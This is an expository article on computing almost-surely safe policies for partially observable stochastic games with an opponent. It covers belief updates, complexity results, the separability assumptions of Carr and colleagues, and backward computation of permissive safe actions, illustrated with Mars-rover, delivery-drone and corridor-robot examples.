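# Safe policies for partially observable games, computed on the fully observable part of the state

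## What problem does the method solve, and why is it hard?

A partially observable stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who act over time, where chance affects what happens and at least one player cannot see the whole situation. Researchers use such games to study robots, air-traffic control and the defence of computer networks. In one task that comes up in these fields, a controlled player, the agent, sees only part of the situation and faces an uncontrolled opponent whose moves nobody can predict. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while never entering certain forbidden situations, whatever the opponent does.

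*Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example inspired by Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA paired with its Perseverance rover on Mars. A robot collects rock samples, with only an unreliable sensor to tell which rocks are worth having. It also has to recharge every five time steps, and a second machine decides which of two charging stations is active. The robot may occasionally misjudge a rock, but it must never run out of charge, whatever the second machine chooses.

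The paper shows how to compute plans for such cases, under conditions on what the agent sees and what its reward depends on. Without some conditions of this kind, no algorithm solves every case.

### Acting with and without full sight

The simplest model has one agent that sees everything. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted reward,

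$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives after twenty steps counts for about 0.36. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the same sum describes an agent whose run ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. For an MDP, some best policy looks only at the current state, and computers can find one efficiently.

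A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After each move it receives an observation $z$, with a probability $O(z \mid s',a)$ that depends on the action and the state it led to. The agent can then keep a belief, which is a probability distribution $b$ over the states it may be in, given everything it has seen and done. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

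$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the probability that the agent is in a given state after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by the factor in front adjusts this for how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a single rock that is either good or bad, with a starting belief of 0.5 in each. The sensor in the Mars example is right 80% of the time. Checking a rock does not change it, so only the weighing step matters. After one report of "good", the belief that the rock is good becomes

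$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A second "good" report raises the probability of a good sample to about 0.94, while a "bad" second report returns it to 0.5. A good sample adds 25 to the reward, a bad one subtracts 25, and every action subtracts 1. Sampling without checking therefore has an expected reward of $-1$. Checking once and sampling only after a "good" report has an expected reward of 6, ignoring discounting, because the check subtracts 1 and half the time a sample follows with an expected reward of $0.8 \times 25 - 0.2 \times 25 - 1 = 14$. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP needs no special category for information-gathering actions, because the expected reward already includes the value of information.

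A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions. The agent needs no memory beyond its belief, because no further detail of its past would improve its estimate of the state. Acting on the latest observation alone can be much worse. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) place an agent on a line of five cells with the goal in the middle. The agent sees how far away the goal is but not on which side, and each attempted move fails half the time. If it always makes the same choice for the same observation, it can keep walking the wrong way, and its expected number of steps is infinite. If it chooses its direction by tossing a coin at every step, it reaches the goal in 10 steps on average. A policy that uses memory needs about 4.74.

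Planning over beliefs is harder than planning over states because there are finitely many states but a continuum of beliefs, so a planner can't list every belief and work out an action for each.

### Adding an opponent

Carr and colleagues add a second player who sees everything. Their one-sided partially observable stochastic game ("the game" from here on) is a tuple

$$G = (S, I, Act, O, Z, P, R).$$

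The state set $S$ splits into $S_1$, where the agent moves, and $S_2$, where the opponent moves. $I$ is the probability distribution of the starting state, $Act$ contains the actions of both players, and $Z$ is the set of observations. The observation model $O$ gives the probability of each observation in each of the agent's states, $P$ is the transition function, and $R$ is the agent's reward.

The agent and an opponent take turns. Chance draws a starting state from $I$. The agent receives an observation of this state, picks an action and collects the reward, and chance moves the game to a state in $S_2$. The opponent, who knows that state exactly, picks an action, and chance moves the game back to a state in $S_1$. The opponent has no reward function because the model includes it only as a threat to safety. It need not be hostile in reality. In one of the paper's driving examples, the opponent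 is a pedestrian.

Assuming that this player sees everything deliberately overstates what it knows. A guarantee against a player who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, do the same in the case of a controller that faces outside disturbances, and call it a worst-case assumption.

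The game is a POMDP if the opponent has no states, and an ordinary stochastic game if the agent fully observes its own states. Efficient algorithms exist for the latter.

### A rule without exceptions

Let $B$ be the set of forbidden states. A policy $\sigma_1$ for the agent is almost-surely safe if, for every policy $\sigma_2$ of the opponent,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\text{the game ever reaches } B) = 0.$$

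In probability theory, "almost surely" means "with probability one". An event of probability zero can still happen in principle, but Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger explain in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* that an almost-surely safe policy has no unsafe runs at all. Any violation shows up after finitely many moves, and a finite run that leads into $B$ under the two policies has positive probability. A policy that allows such a run is therefore not almost-surely safe.

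Safety therefore depends only on which probabilities are above zero, not on their sizes. An action that enters $B$ with a chance of one in a million is as bad as one that enters it with certainty. This is demanding when the danger is hidden, because only the belief support (the set of states with a probability above zero) matters, and a noisy sensor may never shrink it. In the rock example, no number of favourable reports brings the belief that a rock is good to exactly 1. If the rules forbade sampling a bad rock, instead of just penalising it by 25, the agent could never sample anything.

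The joint problem puts the two aims together. Write $\Sigma_{\text{safe}}$ for the set of almost-surely safe policies. The task is

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{over } \sigma_1 \in \Sigma_{\text{safe}}.$$

No amount of reward can make up for a safety violation, whereas a constrained POMDP allows some expected cost up to a budget. In general, the expected reward depends on the opponent's policy as well as the agent's, so the formula is ambiguous unless it specifies the opponent's policy. Carr and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the opponent cannot affect the reward.

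### What the complexity results say

For safety alone, deciding whether the agent has an almost-surely safe policy is EXPTIME-complete in one-sided games, according to both the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues and the 2012 paper on probabilistic uncertainty. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time at most exponential in the size of the game, and that the problem is as hard as any solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve it in polynomial time on every game. This result does not depend on an open conjecture, as hardness results built on NP do, because mathematicians have proved that strictly more problems can be solved in exponential time than in polynomial time.

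The exponential growth comes from tracking belief supports, the sets of states the agent could be in. Safety depends only on which states are possible, so the standard algorithm replaces the game with a larger, fully visible one whose positions are these sets. Thirty states that look alike to the agent can form more than a billion sets. Many of them may never arise in a particular game, but a general-purpose tool cannot rule out the worst case. The policy itself may also be large. According to the survey, exponential memory is always enough for safety and is sometimes necessary.

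The problem is hard mainly because part of the state is hidden, not because there is an opponent. It is already EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs, which have no opponent, but it takes only linear time in games where both players see the full state. The method of Carr and colleagues takes advantage of this difference.

Relaxing the rule, for example to "avoid the forbidden states with probability at least 99%", makes the problem harder in the general case. Once the threshold is below one, the exact probabilities matter again and the sets of possible states no longer suffice. The survey lists this threshold question as undecidable for POMDPs and for one-sided games, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however long it runs.

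Maximizing reward is also hard. The policy-existence problem is to decide, given a POMDP and a number, whether some policy's expected reward over an unlimited horizon reaches that number. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that this problem is undecidable. The result also covers discounted reward, according to the review of earlier work in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). The joint problem is at least as hard, because a game with no opponent and no forbidden states is a POMDP.

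For discounted reward, undecidability means that no procedure can always settle whether the best achievable value reaches a given number exactly, but a procedure can still approximate that value. If no single reward exceeds 25 in size and $\gamma = 0.95$, then everything after step 122 changes the total by less than 1, so a plan for the first 122 steps can come close to the optimum.

Finding such a plan still takes a lot of computation. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a plan as a tree that branches on each possible observation. With five actions and two observations, there are 5 plans of one step, 125 of two, 78,125 of three and about 30 billion of four. Their algorithms discard plans that are not the best choice for any belief, which usually removes most of them. Later approximate solvers handle much larger problems, and Carr and colleagues cite methods that find near-optimal policies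 for POMDPs with millions of states.

Another approach is to limit the agent's memory. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, note that the problem becomes decidable for policies with finite memory, though the best of these may be worse than the best policy overall. Even for policies with no memory, deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely.

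In the joint problem, a policy that earns 98% of the best possible reward is good enough for most purposes, but it fails if it doesn't avoid the forbidden states even 2% of the time.

### How far general solvers have come

Solvers for one-sided games in full generality exist, and they are improving. In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (AAAI 2026), Hammar and Alpcan write that before their work, only heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) had performed reliably on these games, and only on small ones. Their games differ slightly from the one above in that both players act at every step and the opponent tries to minimise the agent's reward.

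The SAB method picks a finite set of representative beliefs and assigns every other belief to one or more of them, for instance to the nearest. This leaves a game with finitely many visible positions. The algorithm guesses a value for each position, then repeatedly recomputes every value from the current values of the positions that can come next, until the values converge. Each round requires solving one linear program per representative belief.

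When each belief maps to exactly one representative, the error in the computed values is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the most that the true value varies among beliefs sharing a representative. The tests use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is $100\epsilon$. Making $\epsilon$ small requires a fine grid, and the number of points in a fine grid grows quickly with the number of states. A grid that divides probability into tenths has 11 points for two states, 1,001 for five and 352,716 for twelve, the number of states in the largest pursuit game in the comparison.

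SAB and HSVI were compared on three kinds of game: stopping an intruder in a network, chasing an evader on a grid, and patrolling a set of targets. On average, SAB took about 33 seconds to bring the error down to 10, 79% less than the 162 seconds HSVI took. HSVI reached slightly lower errors given enough time. But an error of 10 is a loose target, because the true values in the smallest stopping game lie roughly between $-24$ and $-16$.

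SAB also handled a network of 500 components with 10,000 possible observations, which is too large for HSVI. For this network, the researchers used knowledge of the game to choose 100 representative beliefs, in each of which the agent is unsure between just two states. SAB found strategies that were harder to exploit than those of a reinforcement-learning method, and found them sooner. Nobody can compute the true values of a game that size, so exploitability was measured only approximately.

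Hammar and Alpcan make progress on the reward part of the problem but do not address safety. They optimise the expected discounted reward, and their guarantee concerns the error in that reward. They do not separately restrict which states the agent may enter.

A huge penalty on the forbidden states would not fix this. For any finite penalty, an agent that maximises expected reward may still accept a violation if it is unlikely enough or far enough away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 500 steps ahead is discounted to less than 1% of its size. Raising the penalty also tends to widen the differences in value between neighbouring beliefs, which loosens the error bound where it needs to be tight.

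### The idea: separate the two halves

Carr and colleagues instead restrict the games they consider. They describe each state by a list of features and assume that the agent sees every feature that affects safety, and that the opponent cannot change any feature that affects reward. The algorithm first drops the hidden features, which leaves a smaller game in which both players see everything. For each state of this smaller game, it computes all the actions that keep the agent safe whatever the opponent does. It then removes all other actions from the original game and drops the opponent's features, which leaves a POMDP. An ordinary POMDP solver then looks for the policy with the most reward. The solver may well find a policy with less than the maximum reward, but that policy will still be safe because the unsafe actions have been removed.

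## Which parts of the state must be observed, and what may the reward depend on?

The split into features comes from earlier work on speeding up POMDP solvers. A robot often knows part of its situation exactly. A robot with a compass but no GPS, for example, knows which way it faces but not where it is. Ong, Png and colleagues (2009) introduced a model for such cases, the mixed-observability MDP, in *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*. Its state is a pair $(v,h)$, with $v$ visible and $h$ hidden, so the agent needs a belief only about $h$.

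The journal version, *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. A belief over these 12,500 states is a list of 12,500 probabilities. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope reveal the depth and orientation exactly, the belief needs only 100 probabilities, one per horizontal position. The 12,500-dimensional belief space shrinks to 125 separate 100-dimensional spaces, one for each combination of depth and orientation.

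This saves work because a POMDP solver stores, for each plan it considers, the plan's expected reward from every state. With the split, each stored plan needs 100 numbers instead of 12,500. In *A Closer Look at MOMDPs* (2010), Araya-López, Thomas and colleagues independently developed the same idea and worked out how much it shrinks a grid of beliefs. By their formula, a grid over twelve states, with probabilities in steps of one tenth, shrinks from 352,716 points to 858 if the states combine three visible values with four hidden ones.

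Researchers still use the model. *Learning to Trust* (2025) treats an adviser's reliability as the hidden part of the state, and *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) applies the split between observed and hidden parts to decisions about revising a task's completion time.

A mixed-observability model has no opponent, though, and its hidden part can influence the visible one, because the probability of the next visible value, $p(v' \mid v,h,a)$, depends on $h$. For example, a current in some parts of the sea might carry the vehicle deeper. This is fine while the solver keeps both parts of the state, but it becomes a problem if we want to drop the hidden part, as Carr and colleagues do to compute the safe actions.

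### The two assumptions

In their game, a state has the form $(x^r, x^s, y, t)$. The features $x^r$ are hidden from the agent, and $x^s$ are its own safety-relevant features, which it sees exactly. The opponent can change the features $y$, which the agent also sees exactly. The entry $t$ records whose turn it is. Each of $x^r$, $x^s$ and $y$ can contain several features, and $x$ stands for $x^r$ and $x^s$ together.

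The reward separability assumption keeps the opponent away from everything that affects the reward:

$$R : X \times Act_1 \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad O : X \to \text{Distr}(Z), \qquad P_2 : Y \times Act_2 \to \text{Distr}(Y).$$

Here $Act_1$ and $Act_2$ are the two players' actions, and $\text{Distr}(Z)$ is the set of probability distributions over the observations $Z$. The reward depends on $x$ and the agent's action, the observations depend on $x$, and the opponent's moves change only $y$. The opponent therefore can't reduce the reward, interfere with the sensor, or change anything that would later do either.

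The safety separability assumption keeps the hidden features out of the safety rule. Whether a state is in the forbidden set $B$ depends only on $x^s$ and $y$:

$$(x^r_1, x^s, y, t) \in B \iff (x^r_2, x^s, y, t) \in B \quad \text{for all } x^r_1, x^r_2.$$

The noisy observation $z$ now carries information about $x^r$ only, and the agent receives the exact values of $x^s$ and $y$ alongside it.

### Two smaller models

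With these assumptions, the game yields two smaller models. The reward POMDP comes from the projection $f_r(x,y,t) = x$, which drops the opponent's features and the turn. It keeps the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and its transition probabilities add up over the values of $y$ that the agent's move can lead to:

$$P_r(x' \mid x,a) = \sum_{y'} P_1(x',y' \mid x,y,a).$$

The opponent's turn leaves $x$ unchanged and needs no separate step, so one step of the POMDP covers a full round of the game. The formula defines a POMDP only if its right-hand side is the same for every $y$. Once actions are restricted to safe ones, the allowed actions also depend on $y$, and whether the method is optimal depends on how the planner handles this.

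The projection $f_s(x^r,x^s,y,t) = (x^s,y,t)$ produces the safety game by dropping the hidden features $x^r$ from the state. The safety game keeps both players and needs no observations or rewards. The agent sees everything that remains in the state, so it can choose its action from the current state without keeping a belief.

The Mars example shows how much the projections reduce the number of states. The sampling robot moves among seven rooms and has six charge levels. One of two charging stations is active, and each of three rocks is good or bad. Ignoring whose turn it is, there are $7 \times 6 \times 2 \times 8 = 672$ states. The safety game uses only the room, the charge level and the active station, so it has 84 states. The reward POMDP uses only the room and the rocks, so it has 56. Safety and reward can depend on the same feature, such as the room, as long as the agent sees it.

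### The delivery drone

Carr and colleagues motivate their assumptions with the example of a delivery drone, inspired by an Amazon concept for an airborne warehouse. The drone must collect materials at a company's headquarters and take them to a building site across town. The opponent is a balloon that launches the drone at a random place. The drone can't determine its position among the buildings, and recognises the headquarters and the site only when it flies over them. It can see where the balloon is relative to itself if the balloon is near enough. Wherever the balloon goes, the drone must stay close enough to see it and never collide with it.

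Write $p_a$ for the drone's position on the map and $p_d$ for the balloon's. The split is

$$x^r = p_a, \qquad x^s \text{ is empty}, \qquad y = p_a - p_d.$$

The drone tries to reach its two destinations in as few steps as possible, so the reward depends on its position $p_a$, which it doesn't know. Safety depends on the difference $y$, which the drone observes, so it can keep a safe distance from the balloon without knowing which part of the city it is in.

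The drone sees the balloon only inside the window, but leaving the window is a violation, so a drone that obeys the rule never loses sight of $y$. The rule also makes the safety game tiny, because a three-by-three window leaves only eight permitted relative positions, however large the city.

The paper's formula for this rule contains a slip. As printed, it forbids only states in which the drone is both outside the window and colliding with the balloon. No such state exists, because colliding objects are at distance zero. The accompanying text makes clear that the rule forbids states in which either is true.

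### How the assumptions can fail

Small changes to the sampling robot's task can violate the assumptions. Suppose the opponent, the second machine, could take a good rock before the robot reached it. Including the penalty for the action, sampling would then yield 24 if the rock was still there and $-1$ if the opponent had taken it. The expected reward of the robot's plan would depend on what the opponent did, so it could not be computed from a model that leaves the opponent out.

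Even with the same reward function, the opponent can do similar damage by controlling how much the robot can learn from its sensor. Suppose the sensor were right 80% of the time while station 1 was active but only 50% of the time while station 2 was. At 50% accuracy, a report carries no information, and the expected reward of checking a rock and sampling it after a "good" report falls from 6 to $-1.5$.

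Suppose the rules forbade sampling a bad rock. If the safety game leaves out rock quality, it has only one state for "the robot has just sampled the rock in this room", and that state would have to be forbidden when the rock is bad and permitted when it is good.

Observing the safety features exactly matters just as much. If the robot has two units of charge left but its gauge shows three, it looks up the allowed actions for the wrong state, and one of those actions may take it too far from the charging station.

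### A transition rule that doesn't fit the examples

The safety separability assumption in the paper includes one more condition, its equation (3), about the agent's own moves:

$$P_1 : X^r \times X^s \times Act_1 \to \text{Distr}(X).$$

On a literal reading, the agent's moves change only $x$, and $y$ has no influence on the result. The drone example contradicts this. Suppose the drone is in column 2 and the balloon is in column 4, so the horizontal part of $y$ is $-2$. If the drone flies one column east, this becomes $-1$, even though the balloon hasn't moved. The agent's actions can also change both features in an earlier worked example from the same paper.

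Under equation (3), the drone's safety game would make little sense. The drone has no features $x^s$, so nothing it did would change the state of that game. The balloon could fly into the drone, and the drone could not respond. No state would be safe unless the balloon was unable to reach a forbidden position.

The sampling robot conflicts with the equation for a different reason. It can recharge only at the active station, so its next charge level, which is part of $x^s$, depends on $y$. The paper leaves the charge level out of the robot's reward POMDP, and this dependence is a good reason to do so. A model that included the charge but not the active station could not determine the probability of having a full battery at the next step.

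Choosing different features for the drone doesn't solve the problem with the equation. If $y$ were the balloon's position on the map, the drone's moves would leave $y$ unchanged. But whether the two collide would then depend on the drone's own position, which is hidden, so the forbidden set would no longer satisfy safety separability. The example satisfies it only because $y$ is a relative position, which either player can change by moving.

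### A weaker condition that is enough

The method doesn't need equation (3). Almost-sure safety depends only on which transitions are possible, so it is enough if the hidden features have no influence on which values of $x^s$ and $y$ can come next. For an action $a$, define

$$N(x^r,x^s,y,a) = \{(x^{s\prime},y') : P_1(x^{r\prime},x^{s\prime},y' \mid x^r,x^s,y,a) > 0 \text{ for some } x^{r\prime}\}.$$

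The condition is that

$$N(x^r_1,x^s,y,a) = N(x^r_2,x^s,y,a) \quad \text{for all } x^r_1, x^r_2.$$

The agent must also have the same actions available whatever the value of $x^r$. The opponent's moves need no extra condition because $P_2$ involves only $y$.

This suffices because deleting the hidden features from each state in any run of the original game leaves a possible run of the safety game. If the agent uses only actions that keep the safety game out of $B$, the original game also stays out of $B$.

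The condition also ensures that the safety game excludes only actions that are unsafe in the original game. Suppose that after some action in the safety game, the opponent and chance can together bring about a forbidden state whatever the agent does next. Each step is also possible in the original game, for every value of the hidden features, so the forbidden state has a positive probability there. The agent's observations of $x^r$ can't help it avoid that state, because $x^r$ doesn't affect what can happen to $x^s$ and $y$. The action is therefore unsafe in the original game too.

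The drone satisfies this condition in open air, even with wind. Suppose that a gust blows it one cell off course with probability 10% in some streets and 30% in others. Its hidden position then affects the probabilities but not the set of possible outcomes. If some streets were completely sheltered, the set would differ between streets and the condition would fail. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses the same property of almost-sure safety to compute a shield from the possible transitions, without their probabilities.

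Transition probabilities do matter when the safety rule permits a violation with probability up to a chosen threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule, with shields that use only a simplified, safety-relevant version of the state. The method therefore has to estimate the probabilities that bear on safety, and identical sets of possible outcomes would not be enough.

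The expected reward also depends on probabilities, since a 10% chance of drifting off course lowers it less than a 30% chance does. The formula for $P_r$ therefore requires the whole distribution of the next $x$ to be the same for every $y$. The drone meets this requirement if its next position depends only on where it is and which way it flies.

### When hidden features affect what happens next

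If the weaker condition fails, the safety game can still give a guarantee by allowing for every hidden value at once. It treats an outcome as possible if it is possible for at least one $x^r$:

$$\hat N(x^s,y,a) = \bigcup_{x^r} N(x^r,x^s,y,a).$$

The argument for safety still holds, because each run of the original game corresponds to a run of the safety game. But the safety game now also includes runs that can't happen in the original game, so the argument that only unsafe actions disappear no longer works.

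Suppose a robot walks east along a corridor of numbered cells, with a drop at cell 5. The floor is either dry or icy throughout, and the robot can't see which. Each step takes it one cell on a dry floor and two on ice. It starts in cell 1 and its first step takes it to cell 2, so it can work out that the floor is dry. When it later reaches cell 3, one more step to cell 4 is therefore safe. But the state of the safety game includes only the robot's position, not what the first step revealed. The game allows for both dry floor and ice at every step, so it forbids the step from cell 3 because that step might end at cell 5.

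The same difficulty can arise at the edge of the map. Suppose the drone cannot fly past the edge, and the balloon is right next to it on the west side. Flying east takes the drone away from the balloon in the middle of the city, but leaves it in place at the eastern edge. The drone may not know whether it is at the edge, so the safety game has to allow for both cases. If staying in place would let the balloon hit the drone, the safety game rules out flying east even in the middle of the city.

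Taking the union is a standard way to simplify a safety problem. *Abstract interpretation of game properties*, by Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues, states the general principle that a sound simplification of a game must give the controlled player fewer options and its environment more. *AbsSynthe* (2014) applies this principle to digital circuits and proves that a controller that wins the simplified game also wins the original.

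*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems with continuous states, which are divided into a grid of cells. One cell can lead to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second, and the paper shows that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the original system. However, dividing the states into cells can rule out many safe actions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives the example of a system that circles the origin and hits an obstacle only if it starts on a circle that crosses one. On a coarse grid, the calculation finds no safe cells for this system.

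Assuming a plausible value for the hidden feature, instead of taking the union, can be dangerous. To save computation, the Uppaal tool lets users leave a variable out of the grid, and then sets it to its initial value. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless choice of which variables to omit can make the shield unsound. In the corridor, assuming the floor is dry would allow the step from cell 3, and if the floor were icy, the robot would go over the edge. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it has the same value every time the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance, such as a running cost.

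Adding memory can restore some of the lost actions. *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues, 2017) groups all states that look alike to the agent and lets a second player choose which is the true one. The method is sound but can miss a policy that exists. To narrow the second player's choices, the paper adds the last observed position of each moving obstacle to the state. In the corridor, adding the length of the robot's last step would have the same effect but would make the safety game larger.

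### Which tasks fit

Carr and colleagues split the features of their three test tasks as follows.

| Task | Hidden ($x^r$) | Agent's visible safety features ($x^s$) | Features the opponent can change ($y$) | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | position on the map | none | position relative to the balloon | leaving the window, or a collision |
| Sampling robot | quality of each rock | room and charge level | active charging station | running out of charge |
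| Car and pedestrian | traffic lights out of view | direction of travel | position relative to the pedestrian | the pedestrian being behind the car for two turns in a row |

The car's rule concerns two successive turns, so the state has to record whether the pedestrian was behind the car on the previous turn. The lights are a bigger complication because they limit what the car can do. At a red light it can only stop, while at a green light it can also go straight or turn. If the safety game left out the lights, a policy computed from it might require the car to drive away from the pedestrian at a junction where the light turned out to be red. The game therefore has to include the light that the car can see and allow for every possible colour of the next one.

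Robots that know their own position but are looking for something hidden are good candidates for this approach. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies such tasks, including driving to a target whose location is unknown and using an arm to find an object among clutter. It assumes that the hidden part does not affect the probabilities of the next visible value, which implies the weaker condition. Its method is meant to speed up learning and imposes no safety rule. The split between visible and hidden parts would suit a rule about the robot's own position, but not a rule against bumping into the hidden object.

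In practice, many dangers are partly hidden. In the navigation tasks of Winterer and colleagues, the agent must avoid moving obstacles that it sees only when they are close and unobstructed. The 2025 paper by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu includes a rover that must not run out of energy but reads both its battery and its position through noisy sensors. *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026) describes a machine with one visible and one hidden part, in which wear of the visible part makes the hidden part wear out faster. An operator who must never let the hidden part fail can't use the split directly. The underwater vehicle can't either if it must avoid a seabed of varying height, because its horizontal position is hidden.

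Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are "strong in general", but defend them on the grounds that realistic tasks satisfy them and that, to their knowledge, no other method solved the full problem. Their examples only partly support the first claim, because they designed the examples with the split in mind. The examples show that suitable tasks exist, but not how common they are. Choosing the right features, such as the drone's relative position, can also make a task fit the assumptions when it at first seems not to. For now, someone who knows the task has to choose those features by hand, and Carr and colleagues leave an automatic search to future work.

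## How are all the safe actions computed?

An ordinary policy for the safety game gives one action for each state. A permissive policy gives a set of actions for each state and leaves the choice among them open. Carr and colleagues write it as a function

$$\omega : S_1 \to 2^{Act_1},$$

where $S_1$ now stands for the agent's states in the safety game and $2^{Act_1}$ for the collection of all sets of agent actions. If $\omega(s)$ contains "wait" and "left", the agent may wait or go left in state $s$ and may do nothing else. A policy complies with $\omega$ if it only ever picks actions that $\omega$ allows. It may pick them by tossing a coin, by remembering the past, or by using its belief about the hidden features.

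The idea comes from control engineering. Ramadge and Wonham introduced it formally in 1987, according to *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024). They called one controller more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows. A permissive controller is useful when further requirements may arrive later, because it leaves more actions to choose from. In the method of Carr and colleagues, the later requirement is to earn as much reward as possible.

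### Working backwards from the forbidden states

An action is unsafe if it leads to a forbidden state or to a state from which a forbidden state can no longer be avoided. For example, a robot three steps from its charger with two units of charge has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer avoid running out. The algorithm finds all such states by working backwards from the forbidden ones.

Write $\text{Post}(s,a)$ for the set of states that can follow $s$ with probability above zero when the player whose turn it is takes action $a$. The algorithm keeps a set $W$, which at first contains every state outside the forbidden set $B$. It then goes through $W$ and deletes

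- every agent state in which each action can lead outside $W$, and
- every opponent state in which at least one action can lead outside $W$.

These deletions may make other states unsafe, so the algorithm goes through $W$ again, and stops when a pass deletes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is the safe region, and the permissive policy is

$$\omega(s) = \{a \in Act_1 : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W\} \quad \text{for each agent state } s \in W.$$

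Every agent state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the algorithm would have deleted it. If the algorithm deletes a possible starting state, the task has no safe policy.

With some bookkeeping, the algorithm needs to look at each transition only once. Whenever it deletes a state, it follows the transitions into that state backwards and crosses out every agent action that could lead there. It deletes an agent state when it has crossed out all of that state's actions, and an opponent state as soon as one action can lead to a deleted state. For games without chance moves, *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives a running time proportional to the number of edges in the game graph. Phalakarn and colleagues give the version with chance moves, which treats chance exactly like the opponent. The same loop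 is the last step of more elaborate methods. For example, *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) first turns a game with hidden information into a fully visible one and then solves it this way.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot works in a corridor four steps long with a charger at one end. Its state is a pair $(d,e)$, where $d$ is its distance from the charger in steps and $e$ is the charge in its battery, which holds 5 units. The robot can step towards the charger, wait or step away, and each action uses one unit. States with $e = 0$ are forbidden. If the robot is at the charger after an action and has at least one unit left, the battery refills completely.

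At first $W$ contains every state with some charge left. The first pass deletes the states with $e = 1$ away from the charger, because any action there uses the last unit. The next pass deletes the states with $e = 2$ that are two or more steps away. It keeps $(1,2)$, because from there the robot can reach the charger with one unit to spare. Two more passes delete the states with $e = 3$ and $d \ge 3$, and then the state $(4,4)$. The fifth pass finds nothing to delete, and the safe region away from the charger is

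$$e \ge d + 1.$$

The allowed actions follow from this inequality. Stepping away leads to $(d+1, e-1)$, which is in the safe region if $e - 1 \ge d + 2$, so the robot may step away only if $e \ge d + 3$. By the same reasoning, it may wait only if $e \ge d + 2$. It may step towards the charger from anywhere in the safe region.

| Charge | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | 4 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
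| 5 | towards, wait, away | towards, wait, away | towards, wait | towards |
| 4 | towards, wait, away | towards, wait | towards | unsafe |
| 3 | towards, wait | towards | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | towards | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

At the charger the robot may wait or leave. Together with the actions in the table, these choices allow 432 policies that pick one fixed action per state, and infinitely many that use memory or chance. A robot that starts at the charger can get at most two steps away, because it then has three units left and has to turn back. The robot in Carr and colleagues' experiment has slightly more leeway, because with one unit left it may still move to an active charger in the next room.

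Now suppose there is a second charger at the other end, and after each recharge an opponent chooses which of the two will work until the next recharge. Let $L$ be the length of the corridor in steps and $d$ the distance to the working charger. If the opponent picks the far end, the robot is in state $(L,5)$, which is safe only if $5 \ge L + 1$, so the robot can stay safe only if $L$ is at most 4.

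With $L = 5$, the algorithm deletes $(5,5)$ and then the opponent state in which the robot has just recharged, because one of the opponent's choices leads to $(5,5)$. Reaching a charger then no longer keeps the robot safe, so the algorithm also deletes $(1,2)$ and continues until $W$ is empty. With $L = 4$, a safe policy exists, but whenever the opponent picks the far end, the robot must go straight there.

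These limits stay the same if a coin toss replaces the opponent, because the coin can also pick the far end. They do depend on how often the opponent may choose. If it could switch chargers after every step, the longest safe corridor would be only two steps long. In a corridor of three steps, one end is always at least two steps away from the robot, so the opponent could keep activating that end until the robot ran out of power, however big its battery.

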